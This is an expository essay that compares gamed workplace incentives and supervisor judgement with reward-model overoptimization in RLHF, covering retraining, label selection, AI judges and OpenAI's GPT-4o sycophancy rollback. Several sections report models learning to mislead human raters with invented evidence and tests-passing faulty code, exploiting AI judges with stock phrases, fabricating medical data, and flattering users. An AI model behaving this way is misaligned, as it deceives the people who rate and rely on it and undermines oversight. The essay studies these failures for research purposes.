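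| Where the policy starts | Original policy; last round's policy; a point between earlier policies | The original policy was the most reliable |

Retraining the reward model reduced the distortion caused by optimizing against it. After one round, the policy's gold score collapsed once its KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and fell below its starting value. After four rounds, each starting from the original policy, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence, whichever labels the reward model used. Later rounds also reached higher gold scores at the same divergence.

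Part of this improvement came from using fresh labels rather than more of them. A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 labels led to a much better policy in the fourth round than in the first, with no more data. Pooling labels from all rounds improved the result further, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats, but by the fourth round the pooled reward model had 4,000 labels. A mixed sample of constant size did only slightly better than the newest labels, which suggests that pooling helped mainly by providing more data. Reusing old labels requires no new labelling, although training takes longer as they accumulate. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) also pooled labels, over two rounds in which people asked an agent to build towers.

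The experiment did not compare its four rounds, which used 4,000 labels in total, with training once on 4,000 labels of the original policy's answers. That comparison would interest a developer on a fixed budget. Bai and colleagues' comparison of equal-sized datasets suggests that varied answers would still work better, but it used much larger models and real crowdworkers.

Combining old reward models worked less well than pooling old labels. With the smaller reward models, averaging their scores or weights did not do noticeably better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, taking the mean or the minimum of their scores had, by the fourth round, come close to the results of pooling labels.

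The policy's starting point mattered most when an earlier round had gone wrong. Policies that continued from the previous round and overoptimized again in the second round did not recover. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers losing variety over prolonged training. If a policy always writes the same bad answer, the reward model has no better answer to score higher. Policies that started partway between earlier policies improved steadily on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Returning to the original policy avoids the problem but discards whatever the policy had learned, so the policy has to relearn it in each round.

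For most methods, gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores, and found that the two moved apart again at high divergence in every round, though fastest in the first. A reward model could therefore still misjudge the highest-scoring answers even when the average scores converge.

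These results come from small models and a simulated labeler that applies the same standard to every answer. Human labelers tire, disagree and can be misled by a persuasive answer, and retraining on their mistakes would teach the reward model to repeat them.

### Which answers people should label

Chaudhari and colleagues call repeated retraining effective but expensive and slow. At five minutes per comparison, 100,000 comparisons would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Developers therefore have good reason to label only the most informative answers, and an obvious approach is to choose those whose reward scores are most uncertain.

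Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their method drew 16 comparisons at random, revealed the human label for the one that looked most informative, and repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. They tried three ways of choosing:

- the pair on which the reward model's prediction was closest to 50–50
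- the pair on which an ensemble's members disagreed most
- the pair that a randomly chosen member scored highest

None did significantly better than choosing at random.

A prediction close to 50–50 can mean that the reward model has not learned enough, or that people themselves are divided, in which case another label is close to random. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is supposed to distinguish the two cases. Gleave and Irving tested this by training ensembles on part of the human data and measuring their errors against the predictions of a model trained on all of it. Disagreement predicted error only weakly, with a rank correlation of about 0.25 for three members and at most 0.36 for 42. They suspect that the members were too similar because all had started from the same pretrained model.

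This result may not apply to every task. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that similar methods helped in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games they tried. Gleave and Irving also chose from a fixed set of existing summaries. A policy in training produces answers that are much less like the reward model's training data, and those might be easier to identify using uncertainty.

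Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, had more success with unfamiliar answers. Their reward model compares two answers directly and separately estimates how evenly matched they are and how much the pair differs from its training data. It sends only the unfamiliar pairs to a slower judge, the language model DeepSeek-R1, which reasons about the answers before judging them.

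On RM-Bench, a set of comparisons designed to mislead reward models with differences in style, the reward model alone was right 68.0 percent of the time. Sending the most unfamiliar 44 percent of pairs to the judge raised this to 81.9 percent, compared with 77.1 percent when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. The judge alone scored 88.1 percent but took almost twice as long.

The advantage was smaller in training. A policy trained without the judge won 28.1 percent of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The win rate rose to 29.8 percent when the judge decided the most unfamiliar 18 percent of pairs, and to 28.5 percent when it decided about as many pairs chosen at random. On another benchmark, random selection did slightly better when the judge decided the fewest pairs.

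Xu and colleagues used each verdict once, to update the policy, and did not retrain the reward model on it. An uncertainty estimate has less to do here than in Gleave and Irving's experiment, because it only has to find pairs that the reward model gets wrong. An estimate used to choose training labels also has to find pairs whose labels will improve the reward model's judgement of other pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest having people judge the most unfamiliar pairs and adding their choices to the training data, but leave this to later work.

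### Labeling the answers that training would favor

A developer can instead look for the answers that training is likely to make common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose envelope sampling for this purpose. In their setting, a language model judges answers, and the developer can get expert labels on only a few answers before training begins to correct the judge's scores. Labels on the starting policy's answers may help little, because the judge's worst errors can be on answers that this policy rarely writes.

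The method starts with a policy trained against the uncorrected judge. The developer then considers every correction to the judge's scores within a chosen limit, and the policy that training would produce after each one. An answer's envelope weight is the highest probability that any of these policies would give it. The developer draws answers for labeling with probabilities proportional to these weights.

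For an answer to which the judge-trained policy gives probability s, the weight is

s / (s + (1 − s)e^(−σ/β)),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty and σ is the largest correction that the limits allow for that answer. Suppose β is 0.25 and σ is 2 for each of three answers, two of which have flaws that the judge overrates.

| Answer | Judge's score | Starting policy | Judge-trained policy | Envelope |
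|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0 | 99.89% | 89.1% | 36% |
| Flaw A | 1.2 | 0.10% | 10.8% | 36% |
| Flaw B | 0.6 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 27% |

With 20 labels on the starting policy's answers, a developer would probably see neither flaw. Twenty labels on the judge-trained policy's answers would probably reveal flaw A, but there would be only a 2 percent chance that they included flaw B. With the envelope, the developer would almost certainly find both. If the developer corrected only flaw A and later lowered β to 0.05, 94 percent of answers would have flaw B, even though it looks harmless at first.

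Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the envelope minimizes an upper bound on the harm from the judge's remaining errors. They assume that the true and corrected scores both lie within the chosen limits, which a developer usually cannot verify.

They then tested the method on a model that writes medical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. The judge rewarded notes for being complete, which included reporting vital signs such as blood pressure, and it overrated notes that invented them. For each method, another model rewrote the judge's scoring instructions after seeing eight labeled notes. When the eight notes came from the starting policy, the share of the trained model's notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6 percent before training to 19.8 percent after. When they came from the envelope, the share fell to 1.0 percent. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra,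 provided the labels and the final ratings in place of physicians, so the test measures agreement with that model rather than with medical experts.

In a second test, a model answered 58 trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers calculated the effect of training instead of carrying it out. Training on the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1 percent to 37.7 percent. They also tried labeling answers from the judge-trained policy without reweighting them, which is close to an ordinary round of retraining.

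| Source of labeled answers | Trivia errors after 256 labels | Draws needed to label all 116 trivia answers | Medical notes with three or more invented vital signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33.5% | over 14,000 | 29 of 192 |
| Judge-trained policy | 4.8% | 1,055 | 1 of 192 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 | 4 of 192 |

The medical figures in this table come from a shorter training run. In both tests, most of the benefit came from labeling answers that training had made more common, which an ordinary round already does. On the medical notes, labeling the judge-trained policy's own answers worked at least as well as using the envelope, and led to about one fewer unsupported claim per note.

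The envelope had a clear advantage in a simulation with four flaws that the judge overrated by very different amounts. The judge-trained policy concentrated on the most overrated flaw, so labels on its answers corrected only that one. Repeated retraining might reveal the other three, because the policy would shift to the next flaw after each correction, but every round requires another training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues leave repeated use of their method to future work.

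### When repeated retraining settles

Each new reward model changes the policy and therefore the answers that people label, which changes the next reward model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study such loops in general in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use would produce the same model.

Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on how much the data shift when the model changes. Let ε be the most the data can shift per unit change in the model, γ how sharply the training loss curves around its best value, and L how quickly the slope of the loss can change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives ε < γ/L as the condition that guarantees convergence to a single stable model. If ε is half of γ/L, each round at least halves the remaining distance to that model. When the condition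 fails, the model may still settle, but it may also keep changing indefinitely.

The benefits office can illustrate both outcomes. When the manager graded caseworkers by their recorded closures and kept re-estimating the weight on that count, the weight settled at 0.68. That example assumed that staff varied as much in ability as in readiness to game the count. If the variance in readiness to game is ten times as large, the best weight for data collected under a weight of k is 1/(1 + 10k²). The table starts with data collected before grades depended on closures.

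| Year | Weight estimated from the latest data | Weight estimated from all data so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Eventually | alternates between 0.89 and 0.11 | 0.39 |

A manager who uses only the latest year's data trusts the count of closures at first, so staff game it heavily and the manager then almost ignores it. Staff stop gaming it, the count looks trustworthy again, and the cycle repeats. In years when the manager gives the count a high weight, the squared error is about six times what it would be if the manager ignored closures altogether. Pooling the years prevents the cycle because any one year's data then changes the estimate less.

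Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that methods that also use data from earlier rounds converge on a wider class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone, and can do so faster. This may be a further reason to pool human labels, though Wolf and colleagues' experiment cannot separate steadier retraining from the benefit of having more data.

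Wolf and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not cover their own procedure, because a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy trained against it. They saw gains shrink over four rounds and found no cycle, but four rounds may be too few to reveal one. Organizations can also respond abruptly to small changes. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the theory assumes smooth responses instead of modeling what people want. The job training centers that held back or released failed cases depending on how far the center was from its target did not respond smoothly.

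Retraining can also settle on a model that is not the best one. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss after the data have changed in response to it. In the original office example, a weight of 0.59 gave more accurate grades than the stable weight. Similarly, a stable reward model predicts people's choices as well as it can on the answers its own policy produces, but a different reward model might have led to a policy whose answers people liked more.

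## Supervisor judgement and human or AI raters

Every round of retraining relies on somebody's judgement of which answers are better. Organizations also use judgement, often to correct a formula's results after the work is done, so nobody has to foresee every case when writing the formula. Suppose a caseworker in the benefits office closes half as many files as usual one month. If her supervisor knows she spent that month on a complicated fraud case, the supervisor can top up her bonus. The supervisor can also withhold a colleague's bonus if his count doubled because he split claims in two.

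*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) gives examples of companies that might have benefited from supervisor judgement. The food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year, and the managers kept earnings rising by changing the dates of shipments and paying early for services. The retailer Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorized, and the mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs.

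### Whether the employer will keep its promise

A court can enforce a bonus of £10 per closed case, because anyone can count the cases, but it cannot enforce a subjective bonus for good judgement or helpfulness. An employer who promises a subjective bonus can save money by claiming the work was poor, and staff who expect this will not make the effort. Baker and colleagues work out when staff can trust the promise. In their model, an employer who breaks it once can never again motivate staff this way.

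Suppose a private company runs the benefits office. A caseworker's year turns out either ordinary or excellent, and an excellent year is worth an extra £10,000 to the company. Using Baker and colleagues' numbers, converted to pounds, if the company promises her the full £10,000 as a bonus, she works hard enough to have an excellent year one time in six. After compensating her for her effort and matching what she could earn elsewhere, the company keeps £633 a year on average.

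The company is tempted to cheat at the end of an excellent year, when it owes her £10,000. If it pays, it keeps a relationship worth £633 a year. How much that is worth today depends on the company's discount rate, r, the yearly rate at which it marks down future money. A bonus b that brings in a yearly profit of V(b) is credible if

V(b)/r ≥ b.

At a discount rate of 5 percent, the future profit is worth £12,667, so the company pays the £10,000 bonus. At 7 percent, the profit is worth only £9,048, so the company would rather keep the £10,000, though it could still credibly promise a bonus of about £8,900. At 10 percent, it could not credibly promise any bonus.

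The discount rate also includes the chance that the relationship will end. A 2 percent chance each year that the job will disappear raises a 5 percent rate to just over 7 percent, which is high enough that staff would not believe a promise of the full bonus. A company that expects to lose its contract to run the office would therefore find it hard to motivate staff with promises.

### How a formula supports or undermines the promise

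The company could also pay a bonus on the count of closed cases. In the model, an hour's effort raises the count and the caseworker's real contribution equally on average, but the two effects differ from day to day. She knows each day's effects before she starts work, so the bonus makes her work hardest on days when effort mostly raises the count, rather than on days when it mostly raises her real contribution. The variance of effort's effect on the count measures how distorted the count is, and a variance of zero would make it a perfect measure.

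A formula can strengthen the company's promise by making the relationship more profitable, which gives the company more to lose by cheating. It can also weaken the promise, because the company can go on paying by the count after staff stop believing its promises. The table applies the model's equations at a discount rate of 8 percent.

| Distortion of the count (variance) | Subjective bonus | Formula bonus | Profit, as a share of the best possible |
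|---|---|---|---|
| No count available | £6,900 | none | 88% |
| 4 | £7,300 | £500 | 92% |
| 2 | £5,600 | £1,500 | 83% |
| 1 | £800 | £4,600 | 44% |
| 0.5 | none | £6,700 | 56% |
| 0.1 | none | £9,100 | 88% |

A mediocre formula can do more harm than a very bad one. With a variance of 4, the count is so misleading that the company would lose money by relying on it alone. The count is therefore no fallback if the company breaks its promises, but a small bonus based on it adds some profit and lets the company promise more. With a variance of 1, the company could make money from the formula alone, so it has little to lose by breaking its promises. Staff then believe a promise of only £800, and the company earns half as much as it would if nobody could count cases.

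This result depends on staff being willing to work for formula pay after the employer has cheated them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that staff may not be willing, because long-running formulas also need trust, such as trust that the company won't raise the target as soon as staff meet it. If a broken promise would end the relationship completely, the credible bonus at a variance of 1 would be about £7,600 instead of £800.

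A supervisor can also judge how misleading the count was and adjust the rate of pay. If the usual rate is £10 per closure, the right rate is £5 in a month of easy files, when an hour's work closes twice as many as usual, and £20 in a month when it closes half as many. The company is most tempted to cheat in the hard months, when it owes the largest discretionary sums. Guaranteeing £5 per closure in writing cuts the largest discretionary payment from £20 to £15 per closure without distorting anything. If staff still doubt that the company will pay the £15, it should guarantee somewhat more than £5 and accept that it will overpay in the easy months.

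Baker and colleagues illustrate the model with Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment. Its workers earned about half of their pay from piece rates and half from a year-end bonus, which supervisors divided by rating each worker on qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The bonuses took half of the company's profits before tax and bonuses, so it could have saved a great deal by underpaying for one year. But its workers were more than twice as productive as the industry average, partly because of the piece rates, and their trust was worth more than the saving. Baker and colleagues chose the example because it fits the model, and other things about Lincoln may explain its success.

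### Supervisors with favorites

A promise is also worth little if the supervisor misreports the work. *Favoritism in Organizations* (Prendergast and Topel, 1996) models a supervisor who likes some staff and dislikes others. Senior managers use the supervisor's report to set staff pay. They also have their own rough impression of the work, and cut the supervisor's pay when the report differs from it.

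Let η be how much the supervisor cares about each extra pound that a worker gets, π the pounds that each point in the report is worth to the worker, and λ the strength of the penalty. By adding b undeserved points, the supervisor gains ηπb in satisfaction and expects to lose λb²/2 in pay. The best exaggeration for the supervisor is

b = ηπ/λ.

Suppose a supervisor values £1 for a favorite as much as 10p for herself, each point is worth £100, and λ is £5. She adds two points, and the favorite gets an undeserved £200. If the office doubles the value of a point to £200, she adds four points and the favorite gets £800, four times as much. Judgement, too, therefore becomes more distorted as the stakes rise, and a manager who replaces a gamed formula with an equally large discretionary bonus may only move the distortion from the caseworker to the supervisor.

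A supervisor who is penalized when her ratings differ from a second opinion reports what senior managers are likely to have seen, which is usually less extreme than what she saw herself. If everybody expected a score of 50 and she observed 70, she might report 60. Ratings then bunch around the expected score. When favoritism is harmful, this makes matters worse, because the office in this example has to pay twice as much per reported point to give staff the same incentive, and that encourages favoritism. Prendergast and Topel (1993), an earlier version of the paper, warns that such checks can produce "yes men".

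Prendergast and Topel conclude that where favoritism is costly, employers should give supervisors' reports less weight than their accuracy would justify and rely more on facts that nobody can manipulate, such as length of service. This resembles the earlier result that a manager should underuse data that staff can inflate. Their conclusion may explain why, in a study they cite, only 14 percent of nonunion firms decided layoffs by productivity alone, without considering seniority. Employers could also consider seniority for other reasons, such as to reward loyalty.

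In the model, supervisors enjoy having power over other people's pay, so they may accept a lower salary in return for it. More surprisingly, if the employer can reduce their salary by the right amount, and favoritism does no harm except to make pay less predictable, the employer has no reason to weaken incentives at all. This result counts the supervisor's enjoyment as a benefit, weighed against the risk to staff. Claimants gain nothing from a supervisor's enjoyment of rewarding friends, so the result offers them little comfort.

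In this model, the favorites do nothing to earn their status. Prendergast and Topel credit Milgrom and Roberts with studying the related problem of staff who spend working time lobbying their superiors. A caseworker who spends an hour a week praising her supervisor's ideas is gaming the judgement, just as one who splits claims is gaming the count, and the flattery may be harder to detect. Manheim adds that managers who can choose when to apply a measure may use it to disguise decisions they made for other reasons.

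### What happens in workplaces

According to Prendergast and Topel, psychologists have documented compressed ratings many times and have found that supervisors distort ratings more when money depends on the ratings. A 1987 study of the US Navy found that supervisors considered the consequences of a high or low rating and chose the one most likely to produce the result they wanted. Managers also worry that tying ratings to pay leads to leniency. A 1991 review by Milkovich and Wigdor describes a rule of thumb that firms should keep appraisals separate from merit pay, because a manager who wants to give somebody a raise will inflate the rating, and the firm may then promote people beyond their abilities or fail to notice who needs training.

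It is usually hard to prove that a rating is too generous or too close to the average, because researchers seldom have a better measure of the work. Soccer is an exception, because anyone can time how long a referee lets a match run. *Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios and Prendergast, 2001) found that Spanish referees shortened close games when the home team was ahead and lengthened them when it was behind, but showed no such bias in games that were not close. When the rewards for winning rose, the bias changed much as the favoritism model predicts. The size and makeup of the crowd also affected the bias, which suggests that referees wanted to please the spectators. A supervisor who has to work beside the people she rates is under similar pressure.

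Some of the best evidence on discretionary bonuses comes from a survey of US car dealerships. In *Determinants and Effects of Subjectivity in Incentives*, Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004) collected data on 526 department managers in 250 dealerships. Many of these managers could earn both formula bonuses, based on results such as profit or the number of cars sold, and a bonus at their superior's discretion.

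Dealerships relied more on discretionary bonuses where the formulas were likely to miss something, for example when a dealership invested more in intangible assets with a long-term payoff or its departments depended more on one another. They also used discretion more when the formula's target was hard to reach and missing it had serious consequences, and when they were making a loss. In these two cases, the bonus seems to have protected managers from bad luck.

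*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2004), a companion paper, uses managers' answers from the same survey about how risky each measure was, whether it encouraged short-term thinking or discouraged cooperation, and whether people could manipulate it. Dealerships appeared to tie the most bonus money to their best measure and to use smaller bonuses, including discretionary ones, to make up for its faults. Chicago Booth Review's *Forget about CEOs, how Should We Pay Employees?* (2013) reports that discretionary bonuses were more likely where managers said the numbers were easier to manipulate. It takes this as evidence that employers use judgement to punish and deter gaming.

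That reading is plausible, but the survey shows only where dealerships use discretion and doesn't measure how much gaming it prevents. The bonuses were not randomly assigned, and dealerships with easily manipulated figures may differ from others in many ways.

The survey suggests that trust matters. Discretionary bonuses had larger effects on managers' satisfaction with their pay, productivity and profitability when managers had worked at the dealership longer. Gibbs and colleagues treat long service as a sign of trust, and on that reading the result fits the model of credible promises. But managers who distrust their superiors may leave early, and those who stay may also be better at the job or at getting along with the boss.

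### Raters who can be convinced

Workplace supervisors usually use their judgement to correct a measure, whereas training on human feedback uses people's judgements to build the measure, a reward model. If wrong answers can win people's approval, the reward model will learn to reward those answers too.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training teaches a model to mislead human raters. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to programming problems and to questions about long passages, then compared these verdicts with the known correct answers. Training made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent for the passages and 18.3 percent for the programs. The model had learned to support wrong answers with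 selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tried.

A developer might not notice that training has made a model more convincing but no more accurate. Suppose half of 1,000 answers are right, and raters approve 80 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones, for a total of 600 approvals. If training only makes the model more convincing, so that raters approve 60 percent of the wrong answers, approvals rise to 700. The developer sees the approval rate rise from 60 to 70 percent, although still only 500 answers are right.

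If the time limit were an hour and raters could run the program properly, they would catch more errors, just as an auditor who decides a claim again catches more than one who glances at the form. But developers need many labels, and they could afford few if they paid for an hour of work on each.

Retraining on fresh labels does not solve this problem, because the new labels contain the same kind of mistake and further reward the next policy for exploiting it.

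### AI judges

Many developers now use a language model to judge answers. The model doesn't tire, and it can check an answer against a long source in seconds. It can also score millions of answers during training, which gives a policy far more chances to find what earns a high score than a human rater would. In the experiment described earlier, a policy trained against four AI evaluators eventually found stock phrases that most of them accepted, while its accuracy collapsed.

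Developers usually decide whether to trust an AI judge by measuring how well its scores match labels they already trust, which can be misleading. Afrin and Shihab describe a 2026 audit by Landesberg that used 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The overall correlation between a judge's scores and the labels greatly overstated how useful the judge was for choosing among the four answers to a prompt. Some prompts get better answers than others, and a judge can raise its overall correlation by recognizing those prompts.

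A judge's scores can correlate strongly with true quality and still be useless for best-of-n, which picks among answers to the same prompt. Suppose an answer's quality is the sum of two independent parts, one that depends on the prompt, with a variance of 4, and one that depends on the answer, with a variance of 1. A judge that measures the first part perfectly and the second not at all has a correlation of √(4/5), or 0.89, with true quality. But it gives all the answers to any one prompt the same score, so it can't choose between them. Similarly, a supervisor could earn a reputation for accuracy by knowing that the housing team does better work than the pensions team, without being able to tell good caseworkers from bad ones within either team. A developer should therefore test a judge on answers to the same prompt.

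Another way to test a judge is to change an answer in ways that should not affect its quality and see whether the score moves. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Akter and colleagues (2026) that uses such controlled changes to separate real improvements from features a policy could exploit. If adding a confident closing sentence raises the score by a point, a policy will probably learn to add such sentences. These tests can find only the weaknesses someone thought to look for.

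A second judge is a better check if its biases differ from the first one's. Afrin and Shihab point to evidence that language models favor their own outputs, and that a model's family also affects its judgements. A judge kept out of training may therefore still not be independent, just as an outside auditor can have reasons to please the firm it audits. Baker and colleagues make a similar suggestion for human supervisors, using university tenure committees as an example. A candidate can win over one senior colleague by doing whatever that person values, but pleasing several with different biases is much harder, and harder still if the evaluators' names are hidden. This depends on the biases being different, because averaging a committee's judgements does not remove an error its members share.

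### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how its testers' judgement conflicted with its measurements of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Developers have rarely described such conflicts.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Users' feedback probably made this worse because it sometimes favors agreeable answers. These ratings are unusually easy to game because the person clicking the button is also the person being flattered.

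Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests, which at that time focused on harm by malicious users. It gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. Finally, experienced staff who knew the company's rules for model behavior talked to the model in what OpenAI informally called a "vibe check".

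Before OpenAI released the update described earlier, the automated tests and the user trial looked good, but some expert testers felt that something was off. They did not identify the problem as flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time without adding a release test for it. The company had to choose between the measurements and the testers' impression, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

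OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. It was validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company called the release "the wrong call" and said that the testers had noticed a problem that its other measures had missed. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it had said it focused too much on short-term feedback.

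This account comes from the company that made the mistake and covers a single release. It includes neither figures from the user trial nor the number of testers who had doubts. To know how much weight such doubts deserve, a developer would need to know how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. The newsletter Interconnects notes that strange models are common in AI development, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky.

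Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the faulty ones and 20 percent of the sound ones. Among 100 updates, they would flag 4 of the 5 faulty ones and 19 of the 95 sound ones, so a flagged update would have a 17 percent chance of being faulty. That is too low to justify cancelling every flagged release, but it is more than three times the usual risk, so a few days of investigation would be well worthwhile.

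The good results from OpenAI's other tests should not have done much to offset the testers' doubts, because a good result lowers the estimated chance of a fault only if a faulty model would do worse on the test. The automated tests did not measure flattery, and a flattering model might do better than a sound one in a trial that asks users what they like. If none of the other tests can detect the fault, their good results leave the chance at 17 percent.

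OpenAI has since said that it will block a release based on qualitative signals even when the user trial looks good. It has also added tests for flattery to its release process and planned a trial phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. The flattery tests measure what testers had only vaguely noticed, which makes it easier to act on.

### Keeping some judgement out of the reward

The expert testers were useful partly because the policy had not been trained to please them. If OpenAI had used their verdicts as a reward, the policy might have learned to adopt whatever tone they found reassuring, and their later impressions would have been less informative.

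Using a judgement to approve a release also puts some pressure on that judgement, but far less than training does. If OpenAI made ten candidate updates and released the one its testers liked best, the pressure would be no more than 1.4 nats by the best-of-n formula. In the iterated retraining experiment described earlier, policies moved more than 200 nats from their starting point. The pressure grows if developers keep adjusting a model until the testers stop objecting, because they are then training it against the testers by hand.

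A supervisor's judgement becomes part of the reward if it decides a caseworker's bonus. It can still add information if she sees the work itself, for example if she knows about the fraud case. A supervisor who mostly sees the monthly figures and how agreeable people are in meetings can add little to the count, and her discretion over bonuses gives staff a reason to be agreeable. The office could ask her to write down what she saw that the count does not include, and have an experienced caseworker from another team check a few of these statements against the files. She would then have to base her adjustments on something an outsider can verify, not on flattery alone.

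## Which findings carry over between organizations and trained models

Many remedies for gamed measures depend on something that only organizations or only trained models have, so they may not carry over even when the problems seem the same, as with a caseworker who flatters her supervisor and a model that flatters its raters. For example, a discretionary bonus motivates a caseworker only if she trusts her employer to pay it. A training program applies the reward automatically, so a developer doesn't need to work out which promises would be credible.

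It is safer to check which assumption produced the original result and whether it holds in the new setting. The finding that training can make wrong answers more convincing to raters depends only on judges having too little time to check the work, and many supervisors are in that position. Other assumptions hold only in part. The multitask model's warning about neglected work assumes that staff have limited hours. A trained model has no working hours, but a cap on answer length or a penalty on KL divergence can make qualities compete in much the same way. If nothing makes them compete, rewarding one quality may leave the others unchanged.

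### What each kind of study can measure

Experiments with gold reward models can trace a whole distortion curve. In their study of repeated retraining, Wolf and colleagues tested each policy every 300 steps on 2,000 held-out instructions, which gave about 20 points on the curve for each round of training. They could see where the gold score peaked, how fast it fell and how both changed from round to round.

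Most field studies compare outcomes at only one or two levels of incentive. Olken's trial in Indonesia compared two audit rates and the trial in Gujarat compared two auditing schemes, but neither varied how much people stood to gain by cheating. The trials are good evidence that a remedy helped at the stakes in place, but they don't show at what stakes it would stop helping.

The field studies measure the true goal better. Engineers dug holes in the Indonesian roads, and a separate survey measured the pollution in Gujarat, whereas a gold model's score is only another program's output. That score also leaves out any harm the model does not assess. Olken had data on who worked on the roads, so he could see that audits led to more jobs for officials' relatives. Training researchers can make similar discoveries only if they measure something besides the gold score, as Eisenstein and colleagues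 did when they counted lists in model responses.

The rise and later fall of the true score probably carries over to organizations. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Staff working for a large bonus will likewise close files in ways the manager had never seen when choosing the measure. The formulas do not carry over, because they depend on KL divergence, which has no equivalent in an office. A manager can learn from them only that a good result with a £10 bonus may not hold at £50.

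Organizations could collect better evidence than they usually do. Manheim suggests randomly assigning different measures or weights to different groups to compare their effects. A manager could also randomize the size of the bonus. If 40 benefits offices were split at random between bonuses of £5, £10, £20 and £40, and experienced caseworkers rechecked a sample of files from each, the manager would have four points on a curve of work quality against bonus size. The trial would have to last long enough for staff to discover the loopholes.

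### Random weights when only the average matters

In the model by Ederer and colleagues, tossing a coin to decide which task will count leads caseworkers to balance their work only if they dislike risk. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise its average reward, without accounting for risk.

Suppose a caseworker has time either to close 44 files or to close 20 and check 20, because checking a file takes 20 percent longer than closing one. At the end of the year, a coin toss decides whether she is paid only for files closed or only for files checked, at the same rate per file. Suppose also that she dislikes risk and values money at its square root, so four times the pay is worth only twice as much to her.

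| Work done | Reward with weights (1, 0) | Reward with weights (0, 1) | Average reward | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 and 0 | 44 | 0 | 22 | 3.3 |
| 20 and 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4.5 |

The caseworker balances her work, giving up two points of average pay to avoid the chance of earning nothing.

Now let the same numbers be an answer's scores for accuracy and clarity. Over many training updates, the two sets of weights come up equally often, so the average reward is

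½ × accuracy + ½ × clarity.

Fixed weights of one half each give the same average score as the coin toss, so training favors the answer that scores 44 and 0 in both cases. The toss only adds noise, 22 points above or below the average for that answer, so the developer needs more samples to learn as much.

A policy trained with random weights might still produce balanced answers. For instance, if each gain in accuracy is harder than the last, improving clarity becomes an easier way to raise the average score. But fixed equal weights would have the same effect, so a developer who wants to know whether the randomness helped should compare the policy with one trained on the average weights.

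One exception is that a developer could train on the square root of the reward, and the balanced answer would then win, as the last column of the table shows. But adding the square roots of the two scores would have the same effect without a coin. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could in principle do without the coin too, because some fixed but more complicated pay formula would give staff the same incentives at a lower cost. They leave such formulas out because people would find them hard to understand, but that isn't an obstacle when training a model.

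Weighting criteria at random can change the result of training if the algorithm divides rewards by their spread among answers to the same prompt. If accuracy scores vary ten times as much as clarity scores, a combined reward with fixed equal weights mostly follows accuracy. If the developer instead picks one criterion at random for each prompt, the algorithm rescales that criterion's scores, so both criteria have equal influence. The developer could get the same result by rescaling the two criteria in advance. If the developer keeps one set of weights for thousands of updates before switching, the model adapts to each set in turn, which is more like changing the indicator than leaving it uncertain.

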